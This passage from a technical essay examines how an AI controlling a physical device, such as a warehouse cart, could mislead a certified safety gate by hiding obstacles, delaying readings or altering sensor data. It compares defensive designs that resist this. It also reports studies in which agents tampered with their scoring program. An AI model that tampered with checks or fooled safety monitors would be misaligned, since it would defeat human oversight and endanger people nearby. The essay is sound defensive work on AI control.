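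Some AI agents also try to interfere with the check itself. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning systems and are scored on the result. In about half of the runs, agents tried to tamper with the scoring program without being scripted to do so. Locking that program eliminated the attempts but added a median of roughly 25% to 31% to the running time. The study covered only three tasks and two models, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. Still, it is good evidence that agents may tamper with a check when they have access to it, and that designers can remove that access.

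The experiments by Luo and colleagues are the closest to a physical gate, and they suggest when training will encourage manipulation. Training makes a behaviour more common if it scores higher than the behaviours it replaces, even if the intended behaviour scores higher still. Most failed attempts to open the drawer made little progress and scored badly. Opening the wrong drawer scored better, so training encouraged it along with opening the right one.

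Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict where training would go wrong in a second task, in which a simulated robot had to put a particular cube on a block. They picked one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training removed the error.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. Robometer, the model that scored the images, scored a successful attempt at the drawer higher than a failed one about 85% of the time. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. In a related set of attempts, a pass-or-fail test based on Robometer accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

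This rule weakens one of the conditions for a motive. A planning AI manipulates the gate only if doing so scores higher than complying, but training can encourage manipulation that only scores higher than the AI's usual performance. If most of the cart's early deliveries failed, manipulating the gate could become a habit even though an honest detour would have scored higher.

*No Free Checker*, whose search for studies ended in July 2026, found that robotics had barely begun to measure this. It covers roughly 150 methods for checking robots, and all the accuracy figures it collected came from behaviour that nobody had optimised against the checker. It groups real-time gates with training rewards because both may be searched for mistakes.

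### No known case with a physical gate

No research paper appears to describe an AI that manipulated a physical sensor to get past a certified gate, although a company could have had such an incident and not published it. Feng and colleagues' survey of robot safety describes the spoofing of laser and satellite sensors as a deliberate attack on the robot. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because very few physical devices have a gate that checks proofs.

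The software studies make premise 4 plausible for an AI whose training rewards it for passing a check. They don't show how often such an AI would succeed in a building. The agents that Atinafu and Cohen studied could edit the program that scored them, while a careful designer would keep an AI away from a gate's sensors and software. An AI could manipulate a scene without that access, but a failed attempt may damage something or attract attention.

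Physical experiments are also slower, but that may not be much protection. Each main training run for the drawer task used 5,040 simulated attempts, which would take a real robot three and a half days at one attempt a minute. A robot may not need physical practice at all, because the habit of opening the wrong drawer carried over from simulation to a real arm without further training. However, that arm exploited Robometer's mistakes and never interfered with a camera.

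Simulations could test this more directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested simulations in which an agent could physically distort its own perception, for example by altering the light around it. To test a gate, researchers could simulate the cart, the lamps and a working proof checker, and train one AI that controls the lamps and another that doesn't. They could then compare how often each AI's cart hits something after the gate accepts a valid certificate. Repeating the training with a penalty for every real collision would show how much of the difference a better objective removes.

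## Gate designs that depend less on what the AI can influence

Nobody yet knows how often a trained AI would try to mislead a gate, so designers have good reason to build gates that would withstand it. They can widen the range of situations that each proof covers, protect sensor readings on their way to the gate, let the gate choose its own measurements, keep a safe fallback available, or permit only actions that need no measurement. Each of these changes makes the device slower, more expensive or less versatile.

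### Proofs that cover every possible state

The simplest change is to assume a larger sensor error. The cart's threshold of 1.5 m allows 1.2 m for stopping and 0.3 m for sensor error. The hidden crate, the late reading and the altered data each produced an error of 0.8 m, and covering that error raises the threshold to 2.0 m. The false reading of 1.6 m would then have failed, and the cart would have braked while it still had room to stop.

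The wider margin keeps the cart farther from every obstacle, and driving more slowly only partly reduces that distance. At 0.5 m/s the cart needs about 0.11 m to stop, but the gate must still require a reading of 0.91 m, nearly all of which is the allowance for error. If the error has no upper limit, the gate never allows the cart to move.

This is sound overapproximation applied to sensing. It weakens premise 3, because the AI has to cause a larger error to get an unsafe action through. It is difficult to find a limit that is guaranteed to hold. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but nobody has a certified bound on the approximation's error, so the approximation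 could not support a proof.

When the scene itself is misleading, the error may have no useful limit. In the hidden crate example, the error was 0.8 m only because the wall was 0.8 m behind the crate. In a 30 m aisle, the same load could hide a crate 1 m ahead while the sensor correctly measured 30 m. No useful margin would cover that 29 m error.

A gate can handle that case better if it checks possible scenes instead of a single distance. The load blocks the lower beams, so the readings don't cover the floor just ahead. If the certificate must cover every arrangement of objects that fits the readings, it must cover one with a low crate in the unseen area. No such proof exists, so the gate stays closed however long the aisle is. But a glass door that lets the beams through also fits the readings. If the designers count glass doors as possible, the gate will never open. If they don't, they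 have to make sure that the building has none and that the AI cannot install one.

### Barrier functions and plausible states

Control engineers often replace a fixed threshold with a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in every safe state. A controller may let h fall, but more slowly as h approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For a simplified cart that obeys speed commands instantly, h can be the distance to the obstacle in metres, and α(h) can be h per second. The cart may then drive at up to 1.6 m/s when the obstacle is 1.6 m away and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m away.

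Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for measurement error. If the estimate x̂ is wrong by at most ε, a command u must satisfy

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The term p is the rate at which h changes without any command, and qu is the change that the command causes. L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how quickly p, α(h) and q can vary from one state to another. On the simplified cart, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is one, so the rule becomes a speed limit of x̂ − ε. If the reading is 1.6 m but the true distance is 0.8 m, an ε of 0.8 m gives a limit of 0.8 m/s, which is exactly what the true distance allows. An ε of 0.3 m gives a limit of 1.3 m/s, which is too fast.

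Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated Segway that has to keep its tilt within a safe range. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave that range, but the robust one did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt from a camera. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the controller allowed for, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

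The paper's theorem also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. Scene manipulation breaks this assumption, because an aisle with a hidden crate and an empty aisle give the same readings. In practice, its controller can also violate the safety condition at a heavy penalty, so that it always has some command to issue. A gate could not allow such violations and would have to refuse the action.

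*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an attacker can falsify at most s of a drone's p measurements, but by any amount. For every group of p − s measurements, the filter computes which states would explain that group's recent history, allowing for ordinary noise. The true state must be among the results, because at least one group contains no false measurement. The filter then considers only commands that are safe in all of these states and picks the one closest to the intended command. This extends the rule of acting on the shortest of several distance readings to a machine that moves in two dimensions.

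In the hardware test, a drone had to stay inside a square 6 m wide while the researchers falsified one position measurement by fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it by 1.5 m. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every case except the added noise. After the researchers switched on the new filter, it returned and stayed inside. However, the second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first, so the test could not show what happens when two real sensors disagree slightly or share a fault.

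The safety theorem also assumes that a suitable command always exists. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does. When their filter finds no suitable command, it orders the drone to stop moving, which is reasonable for a drone that can hover.

### Monitors that come with a proof

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) combines a controller with a monitor. The controller must choose actions that are safe for every true value within the sensor's error. The monitor checks whether at least one possible true value would explain the latest readings. If none would, the real system no longer matches the model, and a fallback controller takes over. Mitsch and Platzer derive the monitor's conditions from the model with a theorem prover and prove that the system remains safe as long as those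 conditions hold.

Their example is an aircraft that measures the constant speed of another aircraft. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 and gives readings of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm, because they differ by 0.15 and sensor error could account for a difference of up to 0.2. But the first reading implies a speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the third a speed between 0.65 and 0.85. No constant speed fits both, so a monitor that keeps a history detects the drift. It doesn't need to store every reading, only the range of speeds that are still possible.

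On the cart, such a monitor would make it harder for an AI to gradually increase a false distance. But its proof still relies on the sensing premise that every sensor stays within its stated error. Like other monitors, the monitor would also miss the hidden crate.

### Signed readings and a clock the AI cannot change

Digital signatures can protect data between the sensor and the gate. The sensor signs each reading with a secret key that neither the gate nor the AI has, and the gate checks the signature. If the AI changes a reading from 0.8 m to 1.6 m in transit, the signature no longer matches and the gate rejects the reading.

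An old reading with a valid signature would still pass, so the gate should send a new random number with every request, and the sensor should sign that number together with the reading. A recording then fails because it contains the wrong number. The gate can also enforce a deadline by starting its own clock when it sends the request, rather than relying on a time stamp that the AI might falsify. These measures weaken premise 3 by blocking altered data and late readings, but they don't protect against changes to the room.

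The key is safe only if nobody can open the sensor and copy the key. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that consumer devices already have protected areas for storing keys, such as Apple's Secure Enclave. If the cart's sensor erased its key when it detected an intrusion, it could no longer sign readings and the cart would brake. They also suggest fuses that disable motors, and containers that destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material during a break-in. They acknowledge that anyone who can set off the alarm can disable the device. Disabling a drone in flight would be much worse than the inconvenience of stopping a cart.

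Tamper detection also does little against a flaw that was there from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. They propose protecting the manufacturing process and designing hardware that is easier to inspect.

A signature proves where a reading came from because calculating it requires the key. The sensor calculates it from the key, the random number and the reading, none of which depends on whether a crate is behind the load. A sensor that measures 1.6 m to the wall therefore produces a valid signature for 1.6 m. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) likewise explains that no digital security can repair a signal that an attacker falsifies before the sensor turns it into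 data. In one of the paper's simulations, an attacker makes one wheel sensor report too low a speed while a car brakes on ice, and the car skids off the road, which signing the sensor's data would not have prevented.

Shoukry and colleagues' solution, PyCRA, works with sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor varies its signal at random moments and checks that the response changes accordingly. For example, if a lidar withheld a pulse, any echo that still arrived would have to come from another source. The attacker cannot predict the variation and needs time to react, because no physical transmitter can change its output instantly. PyCRA makes reacting harder by sometimes weakening the signal until the attacker has trouble distinguishing a change from noise. Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated it on magnetic wheel sensors and on readers for radio-frequency tags.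 *NoiSense* (2017) uses a separate device to disturb the measured quantity itself, so a recording can be detected because it lacks the latest disturbance.

These methods protect the signal in the air in front of the sensor as well as in the cable. But Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the object being measured, partly because changing a whole environment would take too much time and effort. That assumption is sensible for a stranger beside a road but poor for an AI whose job is to rearrange a warehouse. The wall behind the crate would still return the correct echo to every challenge.

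### Measurements that the gate chooses

To protect against scene manipulation, the gate needs a view that the AI did not arrange. The trusted software in Huang and colleagues' lunar rover does a simple version of this by ordering measurements before it allows an irreversible action. The cart's gate could similarly request an image from a ceiling camera, or make the cart turn so that its sensor covers the floor that the load had blocked.

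Checking at unpredictable times helps against misleading arrangements that the AI cannot maintain. If such an arrangement is in place half the time and the gate checks the sensor at five independent random moments, there is only about a 3% chance that it will be in place for all five checks. But the load stays on the cart for the whole journey, so random timing alone would not expose the crate, and the position of the sensor matters more.

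This design weakens premise 3 only if the AI cannot move or cover the extra sensor or otherwise manipulate its input. A rule in the specification against blocking the camera isn't enough, because the gate would need another sensor to locate the load before it could enforce the rule. Designers can avoid needing that other sensor by relying on facts that people can establish once, such as the ceiling height and the reach of the machine that loads the cart.

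For example, suppose the loading machine cannot stack anything higher than 1.5 m, the cameras hang at 4 m, and the crate is 0.3 m high and 0.4 m deep. The gate must detect the crate while it is at least 1.2 m ahead, when its far top edge is at least 1.6 m from the load. A line of sight from a camera to that edge drops from 4 m to 0.3 m and is below 1.5 m for only the last 32% of its horizontal length. The load can block the line only if that last stretch is at least 1.6 m long, so the camera must be at least 4.9 m away horizontally. If the cameras form a square grid with 6 m spacing, every point on the floor between them is within 4.3 m horizontally of at least one camera, so no load on this cart can hide the crate from all of them.

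This argument holds for any plan the AI might devise with the cart and its load, and nobody has to measure anything while the cart is running. It would fail if the AI could place another tall object near the crate, cover the crate with a sheet the colour of the floor, or persuade a staff member to hang a banner from the ceiling. It would also fail if the AI maintained the software that finds crates in the images. Designers have to check each of these possibilities, and repeat the checks whenever the warehouse changes.

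The cameras and extra movements cost money and time. They also make the gate more complicated, which gives its designers more to verify.

### A backup that can always recover

A gate doesn't have to prove that an action leads to safety indefinitely. It can require only that afterwards a simple backup controller can still bring the device to a safe state. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, developed a version in which nobody has to trust either the main controller or the backup:

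1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the device to a state it can safely stay in.
3. A trusted decision module checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the device carries on with the previous stored sequence.

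The proof is that the device starts with a safe sequence and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so the device always has a safe sequence to follow. A car's sequence might end at the roadside, while the sequence for a group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, might end in circles that never intersect. In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With the decision module, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

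On the cart, a stored backup sequence would be to continue for 0.1 s and then brake to a stop. The cart can do this without any new readings, so an AI gains nothing by cutting off the sensor after the check. But the check still depends on an accurate reading of the current state. If the sensor reads 1.6 m when the crate is 0.8 m away, the module will approve a backup sequence that takes 1.2 m, and the cart will hit the crate.

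Later designs allow for error in the state estimate. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) consider a backup controller that must also work from an estimate. They predict the path the backup would take from the estimated state and surround it with an envelope that contains the true path. If the whole envelope stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the device, then so does the true path. They prove that a permissible command then always exists, even when the motors have limited power. This solves the problem Tan and colleagues left open, that the filter may find no safe command. But the size of the envelope depends on a known limit on the estimator's error, so an AI that pushes the error past that limit misleads both the gate and the backup.

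The dependence is even stronger in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same approach to AI agents that act through text. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act is sometimes dangerous, as when an agent stops steering a car heading for an obstacle. They trained a monitor to predict harm and a fallback to avoid it, and the combination worked well in simulated driving and online shopping. But both parts rely on the same internal representation of the agent's observations, so a false description of the road would mislead the monitor about whether to intervene and the fallback about where to steer.

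A backup protects against manipulation only if it gets its information another way, or needs less of it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, take the second approach for self-driving cars. A neural network recognises objects, while a much simpler program checks lidar data for anything the network has missed. The simple program doesn't identify what it finds, because a car has to avoid a solid object whatever it is. This makes it possible to work out what the program can detect, in a form such as

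y ≥ ax + b

where y is an obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. If a were 0.004 and b were 0.02 m, the program would detect an obstacle 10 cm high from up to 20 m away. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s would then have to stay below about 46 km/h to stop within that distance.

Such a limit shows designers which obstacles an AI could exploit. But Bansal and colleagues assume that data always arrive on time and intact, and they do not study deliberately induced faults. If the neural network and the simple program use the same lidar, a load in front of it blocks the view of both.

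The cart could have a backup that doesn't use light, such as a soft bumper that triggers the brakes on contact. If the bumper can compress by 0.2 m and the brakes respond in 0.1 s, the cart can stop from 0.7 m/s within those 0.2 m. The AI cannot affect the bumper by dimming lamps, delaying readings or hiding the crate from a camera. It could defeat the bumper with a load that sticks out in front, so something like a fixed rail has to keep the load behind the bumper. However, the cart must drive at about a third of its original speed.

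### Actions that need no perception

The remaining option is to permit only actions that are safe in every situation, since premise 1 does not apply to them. The gate could use a list of approved commands, such as Omohundro's list of safe DNA sequences. Experts do the difficult work of checking the commands in advance, without time pressure and without relying on the AI's sensors. They need a secure way to update the list, and users have to wait for approval before ordering anything new. The AI must also be unable to change the DNA synthesis machine's chemicals or settings.

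The approach works when the danger lies in the item itself, but less well when the danger depends on the surroundings. For example, "drive forward 1 m" is safe in one place and harmful in another. Liu and colleagues also warn that a series of steps that are each locally safe may still add up to an unsafe path, so a list of approved commands has to account for sequences and totals too. The gate needs no sensor to count the commands it has already allowed, just as it needs none to keep a record of payments.

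Mechanical limits work even if the AI gains control of all the software. A 50 kg cart has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s but only 1 joule at 0.2 m/s. If its gears limit it to 0.2 m/s, and a clutch slips before the cart can push hard enough to hurt someone, most collisions will be harmless. A robot arm bolted to the floor inside a fence cannot hit anyone outside the fence. A dispenser whose tank never holds a harmful amount cannot release one.

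At the lower speed, the cart takes 100 seconds instead of 10 to travel 20 m. A slow cart is also not necessarily "safe in every situation", because it can still knock over a ladder with someone on it or push a heavy box off a loading dock. People have to make sure that the area contains nothing that could cause an accident if gently pushed, and that the AI cannot bring such a thing into it.

Designers can use these methods for work such as making approved DNA sequences, sorting light parcels, moving parts inside a fenced cell and dispensing small quantities of a substance. The methods are of little use for driving in traffic, performing surgery, flying over a crowd or lifting heavy goods near people. Those tasks require enough speed, force or precision to cause harm, and their safety depends on where people are at that moment.

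Many devices could combine several designs. A catch might mechanically limit the cart to 0.7 m/s, and the gate might release it only after receiving a recent signed image of an empty aisle from the ceiling cameras. Misleading the gate would then gain the AI nothing in slow areas, and in fast areas the AI would have to fool cameras that its load cannot block.

| Design | Scene manipulation | Timing manipulation | Channel manipulation | Main cost |
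|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for every possible state | Works if the scenes considered include the real one | Works if delays and speeds have known limits | Works if enough sensors remain accurate | Wide margins and frequent refusals |
| Signed readings with a deadline | No protection | Stops delays and replays, but not later changes to the room | Strong while the key and the sensor's software are out of reach | Shutdowns after false alarms |
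| Measurements the gate chooses | Strong if the AI can neither block nor disguise the view | Provides recent readings, but the room can still change | Needs signatures as well | Extra sensors, delays and inspections |
| Simple backup controller | Works only with independent information | Covers a loss of readings, but not an old reading at the check | Works only with independent information | The device must always be able to recover |
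| Approved commands and mechanical limits | Strong if the action is safe in any scene the AI can create | Strong for the same reason | Strong if the AI cannot change the list or the machine | Suits only some tasks |
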